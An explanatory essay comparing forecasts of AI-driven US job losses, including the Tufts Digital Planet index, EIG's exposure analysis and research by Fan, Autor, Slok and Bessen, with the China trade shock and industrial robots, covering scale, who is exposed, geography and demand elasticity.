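Journalists compare Digital Planet's index to the China shock more readily than any other current estimate because of its title. Its central estimate is 9.3 million jobs lost, about 6 percent of the 151 million it covers. The index tries to measure how likely AI is to eliminate a job, while older studies measured only how much of the job AI could do. According to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, it projects 0.75 percentage points of job loss for each percentage point of automation.

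The 0.75 plays the same role as the 13 to 25 percent in the MIT memo but is much higher. It implies that employers will turn three-quarters of any automation into smaller staffs. But it is a relationship within the index's own projections, and few of the layoffs that could test it have happened yet. Much of the difference between the MIT and Tufts estimates comes from this kind of assumption and from the time horizon, and less of it comes from disagreement about what AI can do.

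Estimated job losses range from 2.7 to 19.5 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt AI. The low estimate spread over five years is 540,000 jobs a year, about two or three times the rescaled China rate. The high estimate spread over two years is almost 10 million a year, more than 40 times that rate. The central estimate over five years is 1.9 million a year, or eight to nine times the China rate.

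Digital Planet left out any jobs that AI might create because it judged the evidence on them too thin. Its industry figures are therefore gross losses, although they appear under the heading "Net Job Loss." Comparing the 9.3 million directly with the China shock's 2 million repeats the MIT mismatch on a larger scale.

*The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026), a *Fortune* article about the index, mistakenly pairs the 9.3 million jobs with $200 billion in lost income. The $200 billion is the estimate for the slow-adoption case of 2.7 million jobs, while the estimate for 9.3 million is $757 billion. Angelo also reports that employers had blamed AI for about 49,000 layoffs in 2026 as of early May, far below the pace of 1.9 million a year. Employers' explanations are a poor measure of AI's effect because they miss positions that companies never filled, but the index's horizon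 leaves little time for the pace to pick up.

Digital Planet describes its central estimate as broadly consistent with one from Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of workers, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. Out of today's 159 million jobs, that is 10 to 11 million, with a range of 5 to 22 million. Digital Planet cites the Goldman Sachs estimate without a time period, and the agreement between the two estimates means little until both have one. Displacing ten million jobs over five years would be eight to ten times the rate of the China shock, while displacing them over 20 years would be about twice that rate.

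In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, according to the Stimson Center. The job-loss forecast is hard to convert into a number of workers because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. The unemployment forecast can be converted using the October 2026 figures, when the American labor force was 170.7 million people and 7.1 million of them were unemployed. A rate of 10 percent would mean 10 million more unemployed people, and 20 percent would mean 27 million more.

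Spread over five years, that is 2 to 5.4 million a year, or 8 to 27 times the rescaled China rate. It is also closer to a net measure than the Tufts figure, because people who find other work don't count as unemployed. But it might understate the harm if AI followed the China pattern, because the unemployment rate counts only people looking for work, and many of the workers hurt by Chinese imports stopped looking.

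According to Angelo, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, has an even shorter timeline and expects half of entry-level white-collar roles to go within about 18 months. JP Morgan forecasts the loss of half of vulnerable jobs over 20 years. If both forecasts covered the same jobs, Suleyman's would imply a yearly loss more than 13 times as high.

None of these forecasters took a share or a horizon from the China shock. In 2025 the Stimson Center, a Washington research organization, used the comparison without any number, as a reason to retrain workers before the losses arrive. That use is more defensible because the advice to prepare depends on what happened to displaced workers, not on how many workers AI will displace.

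### Industrial robots as a rival benchmark

The MIT researchers offered a second benchmark, which has drawn less attention. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that industrial robots reduced American employment by 420,000 to 756,000 jobs over 25 years, in the 1990s and early 2000s. Heckman and Fang cite a similar range. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate works out to 17,000 to 30,000 jobs a year, or 20,000 to 36,000 in an economy of today's size.

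The China shock therefore eliminated jobs about 6 to 12 times as fast as robots did, so any AI forecast looks more alarming when compared with robots than with the China shock. The memo describes early AI losses as "comparable to, or greater than" the effect of robots, but by its own numbers, AI would eliminate at least twice as many jobs as robots did, and possibly more than seven times as many. Digital Planet's central estimate, spread over five years, is more than 60 times the yearly rate of job losses from robots.

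Robots have one clear advantage as a comparison, which is that employers bought them to do work their staff had been doing, whereas Chinese imports came from outside competitors. The robot estimate is also a net one, like the China figures. But industrial robots do physical work, mostly in factories, and are expensive to buy and install, while an AI system can reach every office in a company through software the staff already use. Anyone who preferred the robot benchmark would have to explain why AI should spread as slowly and to as few jobs. If AI spread faster or to more jobs, the estimate would need scaling up by a factor we can't get from the history of robots.

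A broader version of the technology benchmark avoids part of this problem by counting all automation of the past four decades, including robots, specialized machinery and software. It also makes it possible to test speed separately.

### Forty years of automation by 2030

In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Yale economist Tianyu Fan (2025) asked what would happen if AI changed the demand for workers by 2030 as much as automation has since 1985. Fan had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, judge 19,200 work tasks across 862 occupations. By its ratings, AI could do about a third of them, roughly the same share as traditional automation, but AI would affect mostly cognitive work, while automation has affected mostly manual work. Newer AI systems can do more than GPT-4o could, so a third is probably too low for 2026.

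When employers need fewer people in an occupation, some workers move to other occupations and the rest accept lower pay. Fan describes the first response as the labor market *absorbing* the shock. How much it absorbs depends on how readily people change occupations, and Fan found from American survey data for 1976 to 2019 that they did not do so very readily. In any one year, a 10 percent rise in the pay of one group of occupations relative to another raised the relative flow of workers into it by less than 1 percent, after Fan adjusted for how similar the jobs were.

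Because few workers change occupations each year, adjustment depends heavily on how much time they have. Automation arrived gradually, and over four decades moves between occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the fall in demand. The remaining third lowered relative wages, opening a gap of up to 50 percent between fully exposed and unexposed occupations. Workers recovered about half of their wage losses by changing jobs.

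In the simulation of rapid AI adoption, moves between occupations absorb less than a third of the fall in demand at first, and another third over the following two decades. Wages in the exposed occupations drop sharply by 2030 and then slowly recover. Workers make up only about a third of their losses by changing occupations. The AI shock is eventually the same size as the automation shock, so the extra damage comes from its speed.

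Fan's simulation shows what would happen if AI spread this fast, but Fan doesn't forecast that it will. The simulation also doesn't estimate job losses that could be compared with the China figures, because everyone in the model works. A worker whose occupation shrinks either moves or earns less. In practice, some would become unemployed or stop working, as former factory workers did, so the model leaves out the effect of the China shock that alarmed economists most.

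Fan also compared the shocks directly and found that the labor market could absorb Chinese import competition more easily than AI. AI affects occupations that need similar skills, so demand also falls in the jobs a displaced worker could most easily move to. A financial analyst, for instance, might look for work as an accountant or a management consultant and find employers cutting those jobs too. Import competition hit a more varied mix of occupations, which left displaced workers more alternatives.

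On this measure, the China shock is a mild benchmark, and AI could lower wages more with the same fall in demand. But the model sorts workers only by occupation and treats the whole country as one labor market. In the model, a machine operator in North Hickory has the same options as one in Houston, while in the actual China shock, where a worker lived mattered a great deal.

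## Which workers and places are exposed, and how well they can adapt

Chinese imports did lasting harm to some workers and towns but very little to others. Well-paid factory workers mostly made up their losses, and cities with many graduates recovered better than towns with few. In June 2026 EIG argued that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that coped well with the China shock, and that economists who expect a repeat have therefore learned the wrong lesson. EIG's case is strong on who is exposed but weaker on whether people who coped with the loss of factory jobs would cope as well if AI disrupted office work.

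### How many workers are exposed

EIG measured each worker's exposure to China by how much Chinese imports in their industry grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of the industry's output. By this measure, 82 percent of American workers had no exposure, including everyone outside manufacturing. Another 14 percent worked in industries where imports grew by less than 15 percentage points. The remaining 5 percent or so, about 6 million people and about a third of the country's factory workers, worked in industries where imports grew by 15 points or more. The growth was 15 points in tires and electrical machinery, 54 in computers, 70 in toys and sporting goods, and 77 in footwear.

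For AI, EIG used ratings by OpenAI researcher Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. They had human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 judge whether AI, alone or with extra software, could cut the time a task takes by at least half. AI has improved a lot since then, so some tasks that failed this test would now pass.

Nobody knows what share of exposed tasks puts a job at risk, so EIG tried several cutoffs. If only workers in occupations where AI could do at least 90 percent of the tasks count as highly exposed, fewer than 1 percent of workers qualify. If the cutoff is half the tasks, 27 percent do, which is 5.7 times the share that was highly exposed to the China trade shock.

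The cutoff therefore determines whether AI looks like a smaller shock than China or a much larger one. Chinese imports eliminated roughly 450,000 to 1 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or 8 to 17 percent of EIG's 6 million exposed workers. At the same rate, AI would eliminate 3.2 to 7.2 million jobs if 27 percent of today's workers are exposed, but fewer than 300,000 if 1 percent are. These figures are not forecasts, because some of the factory losses fell on people outside the 6 million, and exposure to AI may lead to job loss at a very different rate.

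### Education and pay

About 60 percent of the workers most exposed to the China trade shock had no more than a high school education, and 6 percent had an advanced degree. In EIG's broadest group of AI-exposed workers, most have at least a bachelor's degree, 18 percent have an advanced degree, and 17 percent have no more than a high school education. The contrast grows as the exposure cutoff rises, and in the most exposed occupations, three times as many workers have an advanced degree as have no more than a high school education.

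Some of this difference could reflect rising education, since the share of American workers with a high school education or less fell from about 48 percent in the early 1990s to just over 30 percent in the early 2020s. EIG therefore also compared each group with the overall workforce of its time. The workers most exposed to China were 10.4 percentage points more likely than the average worker to have a high school education or less, while the AI groups are 13.7 to 24.1 points less likely, depending on the cutoff.

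AI-exposed workers are also more concentrated among high earners than workers exposed to the China trade shock were. The China-exposed workers were spread almost evenly across the top, middle and bottom thirds of earners. In the broadest group of AI-exposed workers, 43 percent are in the top third, and in the narrowest group almost two-thirds are.

The broad AI group is so large that even its small share of less-educated workers is millions of people. If 27 percent of the country's 159 million payroll jobs are highly exposed, about 43 million people hold them, and 17 percent of those people, about 7.3 million, have a high school education or less. That is twice as many such workers as the China shock exposed, and more than EIG's entire China group. AI could therefore threaten more workers without degrees than Chinese imports did, even if it mainly threatens graduates.

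### Why EIG expects a milder shock

EIG argues that AI mostly threatens educated, well-paid workers, which holds at every cutoff if we measure shares rather than numbers of people. It adds that these workers recover from job loss more easily than others. Exposure to AI is also spread fairly evenly across the country, so no town should lose a large part of its employment at once. The most exposed places have many graduates, and places like that have recovered from earlier shocks. If all of this is right, AI could eliminate as many jobs as Chinese imports did and still do much less lasting damage.

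EIG cites several pieces of evidence that educated workers recover better. Since 1940, the least educated third of American workers has always had a higher unemployment rate than the most educated third, usually at least twice as high. More educated workers were less likely to lose their jobs in the Great Recession. The economist Danny Yagan found that the workers with the highest earnings before that recession were the least likely to be jobless in 2015. EIG reports a similar pattern in the decline of coal.

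During the China shock, low-wage workers in exposed manufacturing industries lost about 1.2 times their initial annual earnings over 16 years, compared with similar workers in less exposed industries. Middle earners lost much less, and the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

### Where the 1.2 years comes from

The figure comes from *Trade Adjustment* (2014), by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, who used Social Security earnings records to follow about 508,000 Americans from 1992 to 2007, all of whom had worked steadily in the four years before 1992. They compared similar workers employed in different industries in 1991, and again used Chinese sales to other rich countries to isolate the competition caused by changes in China.

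They divided the workers into thirds by pay before the shock, relative to others of the same age. They then estimated the gap between a factory worker at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th. The table shows total losses and gains over the 16 years as percentages of one year's pay before the shock.

| Pay before the shock | At the first employer | At other manufacturers | Outside manufacturing, or industry unknown | Total |
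|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | −59 | +6 | −69 | −122 |
| Middle third | −57 | +18 | −28 | −67 |
| Top third | −61 | +15 | +45 | −1 |

The total of −122 percent is a loss of 1.22 years' pay, which EIG gives as 1.2 years. The top third's total is close to zero, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 29 percent of a year's pay to a gain of about 26 percent.

Chinese competition reduced earnings at the first employer by about the same amount for all three groups, so employer protection doesn't explain why high earners fared better. High earners made up the loss at other employers, mostly outside manufacturing. Low earners tended to move to other factories, where Chinese competition was also growing. By 2007 the correlation between the exposure of workers' first industry and that of their current one was still 0.43. It would have been 0.17 if everyone who left their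 first employer had also left exposed work.

High earners tended to leave before mass layoffs, while low earners were more likely to leave during them. Autor and colleagues note that in earlier research on mass layoffs, workers at all skill levels suffered about equally. High pay may therefore protect people mainly by helping them leave early. If a company replaced a department with AI over a few months, the department's staff would have less time to leave before the layoffs.

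The study measured pay but not education, so it cannot show that a degree was what protected people. Workers with less than five years at their employer lost about a year's pay, while those with longer tenure lost about 12 percent of a year's pay. Age made little difference. A recent graduate in a first office job may be well educated, but is also new to the employer, like the workers who lost the most.

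Workers benefited most from finding work in industries that did not compete with Chinese factories. Moving to another region helped less. High earners worked somewhat more outside their original commuting zone, but the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

### When the shock hits skilled work

Well-paid workers displaced by AI may find it harder to move to another industry than those displaced by Chinese imports did. A well-paid worker leaving a furniture company in 2002 could look for work in finance, software or consulting, which Chinese imports did not threaten. All three industries now employ many people whose work AI can do.

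Cardiff Garcia, the host of EIG's podcast The New Bazaar, raised this objection in the episode *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026). Adam Ozimek, EIG's chief economist, replied that educated workers had done better in every kind of shock, including the Great Recession and the decline of coal. He added that educated workers start at the top of the job ladder, so they can accept a slightly worse job, while the lowest-paid workers have no lower job to take and become unemployed.

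The historical evidence does not settle the question, because none of those shocks fell mainly on educated workers. In the same conversation, Ozimek says that demand for less-skilled workers was weak in the 2000s, when growth favored the top half of the distribution. Rising demand for graduates may partly explain why they recovered quickly, and an AI shock could remove that advantage.

The job ladder argument is better because it applies whatever caused the job loss. It suggests that few displaced graduates would stay unemployed for long, but they could still take large pay cuts. Digital Planet, the Tufts research center, classes 38 percent of American workers as safe from AI and notes that these workers also have the lowest-paid jobs. A graduate who moves down the ladder may take a job that someone without a degree would otherwise have had, so some of the harm could pass to the workers EIG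 agrees are least able to absorb it.

#### How far skills transfer

Fan, whose simulation of rapid AI adoption showed wages falling sharply, also measured how easily workers move between particular occupations. Fan scored 306 occupations by how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill they require, and used data from 1980 to 2010 to estimate how workers responded when pay in one occupation rose relative to another.

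Standard models assume that workers move equally easily between any two occupations. On that assumption, Fan found that a 1 percent rise in relative pay eventually raised the relative number of workers in an occupation by about 3.1 percent. After Fan allowed for differences in skill, the response fell to 1.1 percent between occupations that rely on different skills. It was 4.8 percent between cognitive occupations and 2.1 percent between manual ones. The figures are related:

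> response within a skill = 1.10 ÷ (1 − ρ)

ρ measures how well a worker's ability in one occupation predicts their ability in another that uses the same skill. It is 0.77 for cognitive work and 0.48 for manual work. The 4.8 is 1.10 ÷ 0.23.

Office workers can therefore change occupations more easily than factory workers, which supports EIG's argument. But Fan's comparison of the two shocks showed that AI also threatens many of the jobs office workers could most easily move to. For a data analyst, management would be a safer move than market research because AI can do less of a manager's work.

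Fan estimates that between 20 and 50 percent of a fall in demand for an occupation ends up as lower pay, depending on how many similar occupations are also losing demand. In a version of the model that ignores how long adjustment takes, by changing occupation workers recovered only about 20 percent of the pay they lost to automation, compared with half in Fan's simulation of four decades. Fan expects workers exposed to AI to fare better than those exposed to automation did, because cognitive skills transfer more easily, but still expects the threat to similar jobs to limit their prospects.

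#### Who can afford to move

Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre built an index of how well workers could cope with losing their jobs, which accounts for their savings, their age, the number of jobs nearby and how well their skills transfer. According to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers most exposed to AI have an above-median capacity to adapt. This is the best support for EIG's view of workers, because the index measures some of the things that help people change jobs instead of inferring them from education.

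Another 6.1 million workers are highly exposed and have little capacity to adapt. About 86 percent of them are women, and they are concentrated in smaller metropolitan areas and university towns. Exposed workers can look adaptable on average even though this vulnerable group is as large as EIG's whole China group, the workers whom the China shock hit hardest.

AI could also harm workers who keep their jobs by eliminating the better jobs they hoped to move into. AllMind's *Millions of Americans face risk from AI disrupting vital 'gateway' jobs* summarizes a report by Brookings Metro and Opportunity@Work on skilled workers without college degrees. More than 15 million of them hold jobs highly exposed to AI, and 3.5 million of those workers also have a low capacity to adapt. The exposed jobs are concentrated in administrative, clerical and customer service work, which people without degrees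 often use as a route to better pay.

If AI removes these jobs, a shop worker may never get the office job that would have led to a higher income. EIG's evidence on well-paid workers cannot measure this loss, because those workers had already reached the top third before the shock.

#### Whether exposed workers are moving now

Recent data give some idea of whether exposed workers can find other jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, matched workers in the government's monthly household survey to Eloundou's exposure ratings and to a measure of AI adoption based on job postings. Since tools like ChatGPT arrived, workers with high exposure in jobs with high adoption have become less likely to find work when unemployed and less likely to switch employers, and both declines were larger than those for other workers.

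These workers still have lower unemployment than others because they lose their jobs less often. They have also become more likely to change what they do within the same job, which suggests that some are adapting without leaving. But well-paid workers escaped Chinese competition by changing employers, and that has become harder. Ahn and Carollo think uncertainty about the economy and about AI may explain part of the decline in moves between employers, and they report recent signs of recovery.

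### Evenly spread or concentrated

EIG also compared the two shocks by commuting zone. The ten zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone. The next 40 had 3.2 times the average, and the next 50 had 2.1 times. For AI, the ten most exposed zones have only about 1.2 times the average.

Concentrated job losses do more harm because a local economy can absorb a few layoffs at a time, but not the loss of its main employers. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the whole country, so it can do little for one struggling town.

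Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, leads the work on Digital Planet's index. Chakravorti expects a very different geographic pattern, in which AI creates a "Wired Belt" that declines as the Rust Belt did. Chakravorti told Angelo in an interview that 14 "knowledge-driven" metropolitan areas, including San Jose, Raleigh-Durham, New York, Seattle and Boston, face 3.6 times the job loss and more than five times the income loss of places that depend on more traditional work.

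Digital Planet predicts that the largest shares of jobs will disappear in San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin, Boston and Raleigh. Durham-Chapel Hill, Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor, all home to major universities, rank among the 25 cities most at risk. San Antonio, St. Louis and Orlando are among the large metropolitan areas with the smallest predicted losses.

The 3.6 figure is hard to compare with EIG's 1.2. Chakravorti compares knowledge-driven areas with a vaguely defined group of traditional ones, while EIG compares the most exposed zones with the average. It is also unclear whether Chakravorti means the number of jobs lost or the percentage, which matters for a city as large as New York. Digital Planet predicts that New York will lose more than 600,000 of its roughly 9 million jobs, the largest total on its list, mainly because the city is so big. That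 is about 6.7 percent of New York's jobs, compared with 6.2 percent nationally.

Among the states and the District of Columbia, Digital Planet gives the District the highest percentage, 11.3. That is 1.8 times the national figure, so even this index implies far less concentration than the 5.8 times that EIG found for the China trade shock. A metropolitan area such as San Jose could be higher, but both maps suggest that AI will affect places more evenly than Chinese imports did.

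### How the Tufts index predicts job loss

Digital Planet starts with what people already use AI for. It counts conversations in which Anthropic's Claude did a task for the user instead of helping with it, and adds similar data from Microsoft's Copilot. It then divides AI use for each work activity by how often American workers do that activity, because the same amount of use is a stronger sign of exposure when the activity is rare.

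These numbers show which activities people hand to AI most often, but not how much of the work it does. To fill the gap, Digital Planet assumes that AI already does 25 percent of the most affected tasks and scales the others in proportion. It then assumes that automation of every task follows the same S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The baseline forecast moves each task five units along this curve, which multiplies the odds that AI does it by about 148:

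> future share ÷ (1 − future share) = 148 × current share ÷ (1 − current share)

If AI does a task 25 percent of the time today, that share rises to 98 percent. A share of 10 percent rises to 94 percent, and 1 percent rises to 60 percent, but by the same formula 0.1 percent rises to only 13 percent. Small differences in how much people use AI today therefore become large differences in predicted job loss. If programmers used Claude more than accountants only because they tried it sooner, the index would exaggerate the risk to programmers and to the cities where they live.

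For each occupation, the researchers calculate how much work AI would take over and whether the remaining work would need more expertise. They convert the result into a change in employment with a formula that David Autor and Neil Thompson estimated from several decades of American data. Finally, they reduce the predicted losses for physical jobs, in the most physical cases to zero. (Their scale for physical work divides a four-point range by five, so it protects somewhat fewer jobs than they describe.)

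The researchers acknowledge that the five units on the curve do not correspond to any number of years. The "two to five years" in the published index is therefore a judgment about the pace of change rather than a result of the calculation. This weakens the forecast of how soon jobs will be lost more than it weakens the ranking of places, which would look broadly similar if the same changes took ten years.

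### Why two maps of AI can disagree

EIG's map shows exposure, while the map from Tufts's Digital Planet shows predicted job loss. Exposure varies little from place to place because almost every city has accountants, office managers and customer service staff. Predicted job loss varies more if much of it falls on a few occupations that cluster in certain cities. Digital Planet expects 26 occupations to account for half of all losses.

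A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose two cities each have 100 jobs.

| Occupation | Tasks AI could do | Predicted job loss | Jobs in the tech city | Jobs in the ordinary city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 90% | 55% | 15 | 2 |
| Office staff | 60% | 10% | 45 | 48 |
| Nurses, cooks and drivers | 20% | 1% | 40 | 50 |
| Average exposure | | | 48.5% | 40.6% |
| Jobs lost | | | 13 | 6 |

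The tech city has 1.2 times the exposure of the ordinary city but loses about twice as many jobs. The maps of exposure and job losses cover the same workers and differ only in what they count. The gap between the cities also depends on the cutoff for counting a job as threatened. If AI threatens only jobs in which it could do 90 percent of the tasks, the tech city has 7.5 times as many threatened jobs as the ordinary one.

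Digital Planet also publishes an exposure score, about 46 percent of which comes from Eloundou's ratings, the same ones EIG used. Even Abilene, Texas, a small city far from any technology hub, scores 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the apparent disagreement between EIG and Chakravorti is therefore about the step from exposure to job loss, where the evidence is thinnest.

EIG's comparison is also flawed because it measures exposure to China by imports that actually arrived, but exposure to AI by tasks that AI might one day do. A forecaster in 1991 who made a similar guess about China by counting each town's factory jobs would have missed most of the differences between places. AI's effects could likewise be much more concentrated than potential exposure suggests, if AI replaces workers in some exposed occupations and mostly helps them in others.

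### Whether educated places would cope

EIG also argues that the places most exposed to AI have many graduates. Raleigh and San Jose were among the places most exposed to the China shock, according to the New Bazaar episode, and "did just fine", in Ozimek's words. Educated places usually have growing populations, and their entrepreneurs find new uses for the workers and buildings that declining firms leave behind.

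Good evidence shows that educated places recovered, but it doesn't show that their displaced workers did. Autor and colleagues found that newcomers took most of the new jobs in exposed areas.

It is also uncertain whether the advantage would survive a shock to graduates' own work. Raleigh recovered from losing furniture and electronics jobs because its software and research companies kept hiring. If AI reduced hiring at those companies, the city would lose the source of its earlier recovery. Losing well-paid jobs would also take more spending out of the local economy, which is why Chakravorti expects trouble for city coffee shops as well as office workers.

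University towns may be the hardest cases. Digital Planet ranks several of them among the places most at risk, mainly because of their researchers and analysts. Brookings finds that they also have many exposed workers who would struggle to adapt. A small city that depends on one university has many graduates, but like a furniture town, it relies on one employer for many of its jobs.

Earlier forms of AI provide some direct evidence about places. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yueling Huang, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that employment rates fell more between 2010 and 2021 in commuting zones that had adopted more AI. The losses were mostly in manufacturing and low-skill services and among middle-skill workers. Most of that AI came before chatbots, so the study is weak evidence about how today's AI will affect office work. Like the China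 studies, it measures only how places fared relative to one another.

Even so, Huang's result counts against a simple reading of EIG's map. AI adoption was already associated with local job losses, and graduates in technical jobs did not bear most of those losses.

### If AI moves faster or reaches further

EIG says its argument could fail if AI arrives much faster than Chinese imports did, since a company can install software faster than a foreign rival can build factories. It could also fail if AI displaces most of the 27 percent of workers in the broadest exposed group. EIG thinks both are unlikely, because replacing millions of workers would require far more data centers and computing equipment. Communities are already resisting new data centers, and prices for information processing equipment have been rising at the fastest rate since 1959.

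Shortages of computing power could slow the overall spread of AI, but they would not protect any particular job. Companies would have a reason to use scarce computing power first where it saves the most money, which may be in the best-paid occupations. EIG's own findings suggest that these occupations are the most exposed.

EIG also argues that the government could offset a large national shock more easily than a local one. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates to support spending everywhere, and an economy that AI had made much more productive would have more income to spend on other kinds of work. This differs from the China shock, when towns in North Carolina needed help that national policy could not deliver. But lower interest rates raise demand for workers in general, so they would help a laid-off analyst find some job without restoring demand for the analysis that AI now does.

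## A foreign competitor or a tool that firms buy

Chinese imports eliminated American jobs by taking sales from American employers. AI will more often affect workers through employers that buy it to cut costs, and a firm with lower costs can cut its prices, win customers and grow. The number of jobs AI eliminates will therefore depend partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. When Chinese imports lowered prices, the added demand did little for the American factories they had undercut.

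### What happens inside the firm

| | Chinese imports | AI that a firm buys |
|---|---|---|
| Whose costs fall | A foreign rival's | The firm's own |
| Price | Falls below what the American factory needs to charge | The firm can lower it or keep the savings as profit |
| Sales | The factory sells less, even if customers buy more in total | The firm can sell more |
| Jobs at the firm | Everyone at a closed plant loses work, including the bookkeeper | Workers whose tasks AI takes over may go, while others may have more to do |
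| Jobs elsewhere | Suppliers and local shops lose business | Suppliers may gain business, while rivals without AI may lose it |

Some American firms bought cheap Chinese parts, or moved production to China and kept their designers and sales staff. These firms often did well, even as some of their factory workers lost their jobs. Their experience is a closer match to AI than that of the furniture makers who closed.

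### Why Autor expects a different shock

David Autor said in a 2025 interview on the podcast Possible, *David Autor on AI's impact on jobs, expertise, and labor markets*, that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock". Rogelberg's *'The gains will be substantial'* (2026) contrasts the remark with the more optimistic view of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Autor was not replying to Slok, who published that view ten months after the podcast.

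In *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, Gardels gives Autor's three reasons why the two shocks will differ. First, office work is spread across the country. The United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone speaking of a clerical shock, because no town depended on them. Second, Chinese competition eliminated whole industries, while AI will change particular tasks and occupations within many industries. Third, firms will experience AI differently. Autor says in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the China shock was "pure pain" for most manufacturers, whereas many firms will see AI as a gain in productivity.

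Autor still expects AI to displace workers. A firm that is pleased to produce the same output with fewer people has no reason to resist the change and may make it faster than a struggling firm would. Autor worries less about a shortage of jobs than about expertise losing its value. A translator whose skill a machine can match will probably find other work, but it is unlikely to pay as well. If AI eliminated a million jobs and created a million others, the new ones would usually go to different people.

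The second reason is the weakest of the three because some industries sell a single task, and their customers can buy AI instead of the service. Autor says that medical transcription has nearly disappeared as an occupation and that translation has changed very quickly. AI is a cheap competitor to a translation agency whose clients now use software, much as Chinese factories were to a doll maker.

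### Slok's lesson from cheap Chinese parts

Slok draws an optimistic conclusion from much of the same research, including six papers that Autor wrote or co-wrote. Apollo's original post, *Is AI the New China Shock* (2026), argues that the China shock hurt manufacturing but left national unemployment low, because growth in services, exports and new businesses offset much of the damage. Slok thinks AI is "following the same playbook" in office work. Cheap Chinese inputs helped American businesses grow and hire, and he expects AI to do the same and create more jobs than it eliminates.

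Low unemployment is poor evidence that displaced workers found new jobs, because the unemployment rate leaves out the many who stopped looking for work. The research on cheap inputs compares places with one another, so it can't establish a national gain in jobs.

Using the effects of Chinese parts to predict those of AI is also doubtful. A furniture maker that bought cheaper hinges still needed its own workers to attach them, so the hinges made those workers more useful. The people who lost work made hinges at another firm. An insurer that buys AI to process claims is replacing work done by its own claims staff, which puts them in the position of the hinge makers, while its other employees are in the position of the furniture workers.

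Slok also notes that half of job growth since 1980 came in occupations that did not exist then. Autor gives the example of data scientists, an occupation that the Census Bureau recognized only in 2018 and that employs about 250,000 people in the United States. But the job requires a lot of education, so laid-off clerks were never likely to move into it. New occupations are better evidence for Slok's prediction about the number of jobs than for any claim about the people displaced.

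### When cheaper output means more jobs

Rogelberg reports that Slok has also cited the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because coal power became cheaper and people found more uses for it. Slok expects demand for some office work to grow in the same way. Radiology is a favorite example. AI has automated parts of the imaging process, yet the number of active American radiologists has risen by about 10 percent in the past decade. This shows that automation and job growth can happen together, though other causes may have raised the demand for scans.

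Whether employment grows depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose 1,000 people review contracts. Each reviews 100 a year and costs $100,000, so a review costs $1,000. AI then lets each person review 200 a year, and competition pushes the price down to $500.

| Price elasticity | Reviews sold at $500 | Reviewers needed | Change in jobs |
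|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141,000 | 707 | −293 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 283,000 | 1,414 | +414 |

The number of reviewers is the number of contracts divided by 200. If sales less than double, employers need fewer people. If sales more than double, they need more. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives the general rule:

> percentage change in jobs ≈ (elasticity − 1) × percentage change in output per worker

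Now suppose the $500 reviews come from a foreign firm, and American reviewers work no faster. Customers still buy between 141,000 and 283,000 reviews, but they buy them abroad, and all 1,000 Americans lose their work whatever the elasticity. The clearest difference between the two shocks is that strong demand can save jobs when the employer's own costs fall, but not when a foreign rival has the lower costs and takes all the sales.

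Two assumptions make the example favorable to AI. The first is that firms pass on all of their savings. If they kept the price at $1,000, sales would not grow, and 500 reviewers would lose their jobs. The second is that wages are the only cost. If half of the $1,000 paid for offices and insurance, doubling each reviewer's output would lower the price only to $750. With an elasticity of 1.5, employers would then need 770 reviewers instead of 1,414. Employment would hold steady only if the elasticity were about 2.4.

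#### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen used this rule to explain why manufacturing industries tend to gain jobs for decades and then lose them, even though output per worker rises throughout. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, according to VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, so people bought much more cloth as it became cheaper. Over that century, output per worker in American cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold, while cotton cloth consumption grew a hundredfold. By the mid-twentieth century most people had plenty of clothes. Prices kept falling, but sales no longer grew enough to keep as many workers employed.

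Bessen's rough estimates of the elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. The number of production workers in the textile mills he studied fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of the later losses.

Nobody knows where today's office work falls on this path. People who can't afford a lawyer might buy legal advice at a tenth of the price, but a company needs only one set of audited accounts a year. Bessen expected demand for partly computerized services to remain about as elastic as it was for another decade or two. The few studies then available suggested that computers had slightly increased employment. Rapid progress could shorten that period by lowering prices until customers have all they want.

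#### When AI can do the whole job

Bessen's rule also requires that people still do part of the work. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. He expected AI to automate only parts of most jobs in the near term, because it then failed badly at many tasks. AI systems can now do many of those tasks, so his prediction is much less secure.

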